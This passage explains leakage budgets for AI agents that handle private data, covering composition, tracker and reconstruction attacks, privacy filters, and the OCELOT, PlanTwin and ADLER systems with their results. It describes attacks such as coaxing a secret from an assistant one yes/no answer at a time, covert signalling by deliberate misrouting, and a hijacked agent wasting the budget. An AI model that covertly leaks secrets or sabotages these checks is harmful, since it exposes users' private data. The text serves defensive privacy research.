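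A sender could still signal the bit by deliberately naming the wrong team. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for each team, the information leaked beyond the correct team's name is provably at most twice the rate of routing errors. The first leaking sender made errors in 1.4% of rounds, so its limit is about 0.028 bits per message. This limit holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret key, but it covers only message content, so a sender that controls when messages go out could still signal through timing. A receiver that needs free text cannot use this defence.

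## Repeated releases and leakage budgets

A limit on leakage per release protects a secret only if the number of releases is also limited. Replacing each routing message with a fixed string held the hidden leak to about 0.028 bits per message. A six-digit code holds about 20 bits, so a sender leaking at that limit could pass one on in roughly 700 messages, which a busy agent might send in a week.

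Researchers use the term "composition" for how leaks from separate releases add up. The number of possible combinations of answers is the product of the number of possible answers in each release, so the capacities in bits add. Twenty yes/no answers are enough to reveal a six-digit code.

A recipient who sees each answer before choosing the next question can often learn much more from the same number of answers. Suppose a gateway reveals only whether an invoice exceeds an amount that the agent names, and the invoice can be any of the million whole-cent amounts up to $10,000. Twenty thresholds chosen in advance divide the range into 21 intervals, so the answers reveal at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. An agent that picks each threshold after seeing the last answer can halve the range every time and learn the exact amount in 20 answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers can reveal at most 20 bits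 in both cases, but someone who tests a policy with only a fixed list of questions will underestimate the leak.

Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025, *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*) recovered an n-bit secret, such as an access key, from a simulated company assistant with about n yes/no questions. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. The answers need not mention the secret. For example, an attacker can ask the assistant for a joke if a password contains the letter A and a weather report if it doesn't.

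### Subtracting one total from another

Two totals can reveal one person's value even if each total looks harmless. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) demonstrates this on an invented table of 12 university employees. A questioner knows that Dodd is the only female computer science professor and wants to find out her salary. The salaries of all 12 people add up to $194,000, and the salaries of everyone who is not a female computer science professor add up to $179,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

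The second total leaves out only one person, so the database could refuse such requests. Suppose it answers only if at least two people are in the group and at least two are outside it. The questioner then asks for the total salary of the five women ($90,000) and of the four women who are not computer science professors ($75,000), and the difference is again $15,000.

This attack needs a new pair of groups for each target. A general tracker, which is one characteristic shared by a middling number of people, works for the whole database. Write T for the people who have the characteristic, q for a total, and C for a group too small to ask about. Then

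q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − [q(T) + q(not T)].

The first two totals together count the members of C twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for C. If T is the seven men and C is Dodd alone, the calculation in thousands of dollars is 119 + 90 − 194 = 15. If the minimum group size is k and the database has n people, the method works whenever T has between 2k and n − 2k members. Denning and colleagues conclude that severe limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics and still not protect the individual records.

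An agent that handles invoices can do the same thing. If the gateway reports that $61,300 is due this week, and that $57,100 of it is due to vendors other than vendor A, the agent can subtract to find that vendor A is owed $4,200. Both totals may cover dozens of invoices and pass any test of group size. To catch the problem, the gateway has to keep a record of the first answer and check the second request against it.

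### Reconstruction from noisy answers

Adding noise to every total prevents exact subtraction, but in 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that an attacker who asks enough questions can still recover most of a database unless the noise is large. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result with a database of n people, each with one secret bit, such as whether they have a certain illness. The attacker knows enough about everyone to define groups, and asks how many people in each group have the illness. Each answer may be wrong by up to αn people.

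In the first version of the attack, the attacker asks about every possible group, which takes 2ⁿ questions, and then writes down any list of bits that fits all the answers to within αn. That list is wrong for at most 4αn people. If each answer is off by at most 5% of the database size, the attacker gets at least 80% of the secret bits right.

To prove this, suppose the list is wrong about more than 4αn people. Then it either misses the illness in more than 2αn people or wrongly reports it in more than 2αn people. In the first case, the attacker asked about every group, including the group of exactly those people the list misses. The true count for that group is more than 2αn, so the database's answer was more than αn. But the count from the list is zero, which doesn't fit that answer, so the attacker would have rejected the list. The second case works the same way.

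Asking 2¹⁰⁰ questions about 100 patients is impossible, but Dinur and Nissim's second attack is practical because the number of random groups it asks about grows only in proportion to n, the number of patients. The attacker lets each secret be any fraction between 0 and 1 and finds fractions that fit the answers using linear programming, a standard method for satisfying many inequalities at once. Rounding each fraction to 0 or 1 then recovers nearly all the secrets if the error in each answer is well below √n. For a hospital with 10,000 patients, √n is 100. Noise of two or three patients hides an individual well in one published count, but not if the hospital publishes tens of thousands of counts with noise of that size.

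The attack also remains efficient when some answers are very inaccurate, as long as at least 75% of all answers are accurate. Some of the same researchers used it against Diffix, a commercial system designed to resist reconstruction while adding less noise than the theory called for. The US Census Bureau reconstructed records from its own published statistics in 2018 and then adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census.

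Blocking reconstruction is not enough to make a database private. For example, a database that answers every question from a random half of its records can never reveal the other half, but it may reveal everything about the people in the half it uses.

### Keeping count when nobody knows the next question

Differential privacy provides a way to count, because the ε values of separate releases add up, as they do for the steps of Urania. For k releases with the same ε, the total is kε. A tighter rule, called advanced composition, uses the fact that the losses from separate random outputs partly cancel out. Except with a small probability δ, the total is at most

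kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

For 1,000 releases at ε = 0.01, simple addition gives 10. With δ at one in a million, the tighter rule gives about 1.8.

Both rules allow an analyst to choose each question after seeing earlier answers, but the original theorems require the number of questions and the ε of each one to be fixed at the start. An agent working through a mailbox cannot fix these in advance. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) defines two tools for cases where they are chosen along the way. A privacy filter takes a preset budget and stops access before the loss exceeds it. A privacy odometer has no preset budget and, after every release, reports an upper bound on the loss so far.

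Adding up the ε values works for both tools. *DDUO* (2021), which describes a tool that tracks privacy loss while a program runs, points out that under this rule the analyst can choose each ε along the way without penalty.

The advanced rule is not valid for whatever values the analyst happened to use. It relies on good and bad luck cancelling out, and an analyst who can stop at any time can stop right after a run of bad luck. Rogers and colleagues construct a filter that nearly matches the advanced rule. They prove that an odometer must sometimes do slightly worse, because its figure has to be right after every release, not just at one preset limit.

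### Several agents and several recipients

Agents make leakage harder to count because they talk to many parties. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, describes composition as the outcome "least addressed by per-step controls". A filter that checks one message at a time cannot detect what that message reveals when combined with earlier ones.

The pieces can also come from different sources. Suppose one company agent says that employee 4471 is away from 3 March, a second says that employee 4471 is Ana Ruiz, and a third says that the insurer is paying for someone's treatment at a kidney clinic from 3 March. Together, the three answers suggest that Ruiz has a kidney condition, though no single answer reveals this. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tests two defences against such leaks. In the first, each agent reasons about what the questioner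 may be trying to learn, which reduced leaks but made the agents noticeably less useful for innocent requests. In the second, the agents consult each other before answering, which gave a better balance between preventing leaks and staying useful.

Recipients can also pool what they know. If five recipients each have their own budget of 4 bits, together they can learn 20 bits, enough to reveal a six-digit code. A single budget shared by all recipients prevents this, but then a release to one leaves less for the others, even if they never share what they learn.

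### A price for each field

A simple leakage budget assigns points to each kind of information. *PlanTwin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a cloud-hosted model plans work on private files that it cannot read. The model receives only a coarse description of each file, for example that it is a recent, restricted document containing requirements. Revealing a file's type adds 0.5 points, its sensitivity 1, its role 2, and each link to another file 3, because links make a file easier to identify. A local gatekeeper totals the points for each file, counting each detail once, and withholds any further detail that would push the total over a threshold.

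On 60 invented tasks, none of the planted passwords, keys or personal details reached the cloud. With Kimi K2.5 as the planner, plans scored 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.84 when the planner saw everything. The coarse descriptions prevented these leaks because they have no place for a password. The budget addresses the slower risk that many coarse details will together identify a file, but its point values are judgements, and nobody can convert a total of 8 points into a probability of identification. Yu and colleagues say the rule is not a full information-theoretic guarantee.

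### How OCELOT charges for a release

Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, set their prices in bits of min-entropy leakage, the measure of how much a release improves a single best guess. Their system, published in June, sits on the user's machine and intercepts each message before it goes to a cloud model or an outside service:

1. Trusted code looks up the rubric, a signed policy for this kind of task. It relies on the tool and the recipient, so nothing that the user or the agent writes can select a looser rubric.
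2. A small local language model, called the defender, marks the sensitive parts of the message. For each part, it states which secret is involved and whether the recipient needs it. It then proposes to leave the part alone, make it less precise, replace it with a template, redact it or drop it.
3. The verifier, which is ordinary deterministic code, checks this work. It searches for patterns listed in the rubric and treats any sensitive part that the defender missed as high-risk. It also puts randomly chosen questions to the defender in a separate session and looks for inconsistent answers.
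4. The verifier reads the price of each proposed treatment from a table. If a part might concern several secrets, it uses the highest price.
5. The verifier multiplies the total by a weight for the recipient and compares the result with what remains of the budget. If the message fits, the verifier records the charge in a ledger and sends the message.

Write cᵢ for the price of part i, μ for the recipient's weight and B for the task's budget. The charge for one message is

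cost = μ(c₁ + … + cₙ),

and the charges for all messages in the task must add up to at most B. The weight is 1 for a service that the task requires, 2 for a recipient that may keep and study what it receives, and 4 for one that an attacker may control. A recipient that nobody can verify gets a weight of 4. The weights don't change how much a recipient learns. They make the budget run out faster when the recipient is less trustworthy.

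Suppose a user with a leakage budget of 4 bits asks an agent to find a flight from San Francisco to Boston and buy it with a saved card. The search service needs no personal data, so the search uses none of the budget. The airline needs a name and a date of birth, which in this illustration count as 1.2 and 1.4 bits. If the airline has a weight of 1, the purchase uses 2.6 bits, which is within the budget. If the airline had a weight of 2, the purchase would use 5.2 bits and the verifier would not allow it.

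The defender is a language model, so a hostile message can mislead it. However, it never decides how much a release counts against the leakage budget or whether to approve the release. In most cases, a mislabelled part counts heavily against the budget or leads to redaction. Attacks designed to get a wrong label past the verifier succeeded 1.7% of the time.

### OCELOT's results

Xie and Li measured leakage by having two language models, neither of which was used to set the prices, try to guess the secrets from everything recipients saw. They excluded releases to services that the task required. The table gives results for their main benchmark of 500 tasks, except the last column, which gives the share of runs in which leakage exceeded 4 bits. AgentDAM is a monitor that estimates the leak from each message but does not limit the total.

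| System | Leakage per task | Tasks completed | Runs over 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCELOT | 0.31 bits | 91.3% | 0% |
| OCELOT with fixed rules in place of the defender | 1.07 bits | 81.9% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 0.52 bits | 62.3% | 0% |
| RTBAS | 1.18 bits | 80.5% | 16.4% |
| AgentDAM | 2.84 bits | 89.8% | 52.6% |
| AgentDAM with a budget added | 1.42 bits | 78.4% | 7.2% |

A leak of 0.31 bits makes the attacker's best guess about 1.24 times as likely to be right, while 2.84 bits makes it about seven times as likely. On the other four benchmarks, OCELOT leaked 0.27 to 0.49 bits and completed 88.7% to 92.6% of tasks. It leaked less and completed more tasks than the five rival systems.

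A leakage budget alone explains only part of OCELOT's advantage. With a budget, AgentDAM leaked half as much but completed fewer tasks, because it could only send a message in full or block it. OCELOT with fixed rules leaked less and completed more tasks because it could also send a less precise version of the message. The trained defender improved both results further.

The benefit of a running total is clearest in long tasks. In runs of up to 50 steps, total leakage passed 4 bits between steps 18 and 24 for three systems that judge or monitor each message separately. OCELOT's leakage levelled off at about 1 bit because it sends each necessary fact once, in its least precise useful form, and repeating a fact reveals nothing new. It completed 82.6% of these tasks.

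A shared budget considerably reduces leakage from collusion but does not eliminate it. When recipients pooled their data, attackers recovered the secret in 1.2% of cases with one recipient, 6.8% with four and 11.9% with eight. With four recipients, the rates for the other systems ranged from 12.4% for CaMeL to 71.5% for AgentDAM.

OCELOT added 18.3% to running time and used 1.4 times as many tokens. Its results on the main benchmark may be too favourable, because Xie and Li generated the tasks from the same rubrics that set the prices. On 200 tasks that people wrote and labelled independently, leakage rose to 0.61 bits and completion fell to 85.4%, still better than the other systems.

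### What the proof covers

Xie and Li prove that the total charge in the ledger never exceeds the budget B. The total starts at zero, the verifier allows a message only if the new total is at most B, and a refusal leaves the total unchanged. The proof doesn't depend on the defender, so it holds even if an attacker controls every label.

The tests recorded no budget overruns in 22,585 runs (4,517 test cases, five runs each). For the ledger's own total, this only confirms that the ledger adds correctly. But the comparison seems to use measured leakage too, since AgentDAM exceeded 4 bits in 7.2% of runs even with a ledger that blocked anything over budget. OCELOT also exceeded the budget in 14.3% of runs without its rule for unlabelled text. If so, the result is also evidence that the ledger counted enough bits for each release, given these attackers and tasks.

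OCELOT's leakage values are estimates of what a real attacker could infer. To set them, Xie and Li had two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3.5-27B, guess secrets from treated messages, then chose values meant to cover the leak 95% of the time. Against these two models, the estimates covered the measured leak in 96.6% of cases. Against two stronger models, coverage fell to 92.1%, but a safety margin and a second check raised it to 95.3%. The estimates for dropped or redacted text almost always covered the leak. Most of the shortfall came from text that OCELOT released in full or made less precise, because a stronger model can infer more from the same words.

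Even stronger models will follow, and a recipient can store a message and analyse it with one of them years later. The ledger cannot increase the leakage it recorded for that message after its release.

Uncertainty in the leakage estimates also accumulates. If each estimate has a 5% chance of being too low, the general guarantee for n parts is only that all the estimates are high enough with probability at least 1 − 0.05n. This lower bound is 50% for ten parts and zero for twenty. Xie and Li consider the estimates conservative in practice and rely on the measured coverage instead of this guarantee.

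The flight example also shows a problem with taking the budget literally. By the paper's own measure, an airline that receives an exact date of birth, one of about 36,500 possibilities, gains about 15 bits, not the illustrative 1.4. That alone would exceed a budget of 4 bits. A workable method of counting releases against the budget has to exempt facts that a recipient is supposed to receive in full. The budget then mainly limits what everyone other than the airline learns.

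### ADLER's ledger

ADLER, a system by Yuan and colleagues, counts an answer's leakage against a budget as the device writes the answer, without using a table of fields. The cloud receives only the answer, not the private document, so the budget has to limit what the answer reveals.

For each token, the device starts from a public reference, a set of probabilities based on what the cloud model would write without the document. It then shifts the probabilities towards tokens that the document supports. Write r(x) for the reference probability of token x and μ(x) for the shifted one. The charge in nats is

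Σₓ μ(x) ln [μ(x) / r(x)].

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the document changes nothing. Suppose the reference gives "Yes" a probability of 10% and "It" 90%, and the document reverses them. The charge is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76 nats. If the reference gives all ten digits equal probability and the device gives the right one a probability of 100%, the charge is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. For six such digits, the total charge is 13.8 nats, equal to the information in a random six-digit code.

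The device always makes the largest shift that the remaining budget allows. Once it has used up the budget, it completes the answer from the public reference without drawing further on the document.

The 34% cap on the chance of guessing a six-digit code assumes one answer and a budget of 4 nats. A budget of 16 nats guarantees nothing, because it exceeds the 13.8 nats of information in the code. In the test with hidden codes, no answer contained the code at either budget, but the theorem does not guarantee this result at 16 nats, where the only evidence is the 48 questions tested.

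Budgets add up across answers about the same document. By the same formula, the limit on the chance of guessing the code rises from 34% with one 4-nat answer to about 63% with two and about 89% with three. With four, the formula gives no limit.

### The price in usefulness

Yuan and colleagues measured how much a leakage budget lowers accuracy on the maths problems with hidden numbers, which come from GSM8K. The local model was tiny, with 0.5 billion parameters. The table counts correct answers in any common format.

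| Method | Correct answers | Average charge |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud model without the numbers | 2.4% | none |
| Local model alone | 41.0% | none |
| ADLER, budget of 16 nats | 2.4% | 16 nats |
| ADLER, budget of 32 nats (one run) | 7% | 32 nats |
| ADLER, budget of 64 nats (one run) | 53% | 59 nats |
| ADLER, no limit | 83.4% | 72 nats |
| Program written by the cloud, run locally | 69.1% | none |
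| Cloud model with the full problem | 91.8% | not applicable |

A budget of 16 nats is too small to help with the maths because a worked solution repeatedly departs from the reference. The local model does far better on its own, without sending anything to the cloud. Most of the leakage counted against the budget comes from other words rather than numerals, which account for only 30%.

Having the cloud model write a program is a strong alternative. The model receives the problem with placeholders and writes a short function that takes the missing numbers as inputs. The device runs the function on the real numbers and sends nothing back, not even an error message, so no information about them reaches the cloud. Accuracy is about 14 percentage points lower than with unlimited ADLER. This approach suits arithmetic, where the model can write the method without the values, but it would not help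 with a question about what a letter means.

Short answers to questions about documents used far fewer nats. Half used 10 or less, and two-thirds used 16 or less. On one set of questions, where the cloud saw only the question, scores were low overall, but a 16-nat budget barely reduced them, from 0.158 without a limit to 0.157. The cloud alone scored 0.097.

### Choosing the size of the budget

Calculating a leakage budget requires first deciding how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a bank will tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance that a recipient guesses a six-digit code. If the budget limits the number of possible outputs, this tolerance allows a thousandfold increase over blind guessing, or about 10 bits. ADLER's guarantee limits an average instead, so the same tolerance allows only 0.006 nats. A budget therefore means little unless its author also states how leakage is measured and which secret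 is being protected.

The agent should not choose the leakage budget, since a hijacked agent would choose a large one. In OCELOT, specialists write the rubrics that contain the budgets, test each rubric on at least 100 realistic tasks, and have a red team attack it for at least 20 hours. ADLER leaves the choice to the user, who knows how valuable the document is but may not understand a budget measured in nats. A product should ask the user about the risk and calculate the budget from the answer.

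The period a leakage budget covers matters as much as its size. OCELOT's budget covers one task. If every task starts with a fresh 4 bits, five tasks can release 20 bits about the same code to the same recipient. Renewing a budget makes sense when the secret changes, for instance when a bank issues a new code. A date of birth or a diagnosis doesn't change, so its budget should last as long as the data does.

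Yuan and colleagues recommend one ledger per document. This is easy to administer, but a vendor's account number may appear on every invoice. If each invoice has a budget of 4 nats, an agent can leak up to 16 nats about that number from four invoices. PlanTwin has a similar gap because it measures exposure by the file with the highest total and doesn't add up clues from different files. A ledger for each secret would fit the risk better, but the trusted component would have to recognise the same secret wherever it appears, including in altered or partial form.

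### When the budget runs out

To send less, OCELOT first makes the message less precise, then tries a template, then redacts or drops the sensitive part. If no version is both useful and within the leakage budget, it refuses or asks the user. Asking leaves the decision to a person who may see only that a flight booking has failed, and who has a strong reason to click "allow".

A hostile agent can also waste the budget. It could spend 3 of the 4 bits on pointless messages, after which the verifier would refuse to release the 2.6 bits the airline needs. No secret leaks beyond the budget, but the user can't travel. Separate allowances for the releases a task is known to need would help, provided the overall limit still covers them.

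Refusals can leak information. OCELOT deducts from the leakage budget according to which sensitive facts a message contains, and deducts nothing if the message is refused. Suppose an agent that cannot read a set of medical notes asks to forward them one at a time, with little of the budget left. If the verifier allows a note about a broken wrist and refuses one that mentions HIV, the agent learns something about the second note. Each visible decision can reveal up to one bit that OCELOT doesn't deduct. The verifier could deduct one bit for every decision, whether it allows the message or not, and once the budget is gone, refuse every message regardless of its contents.
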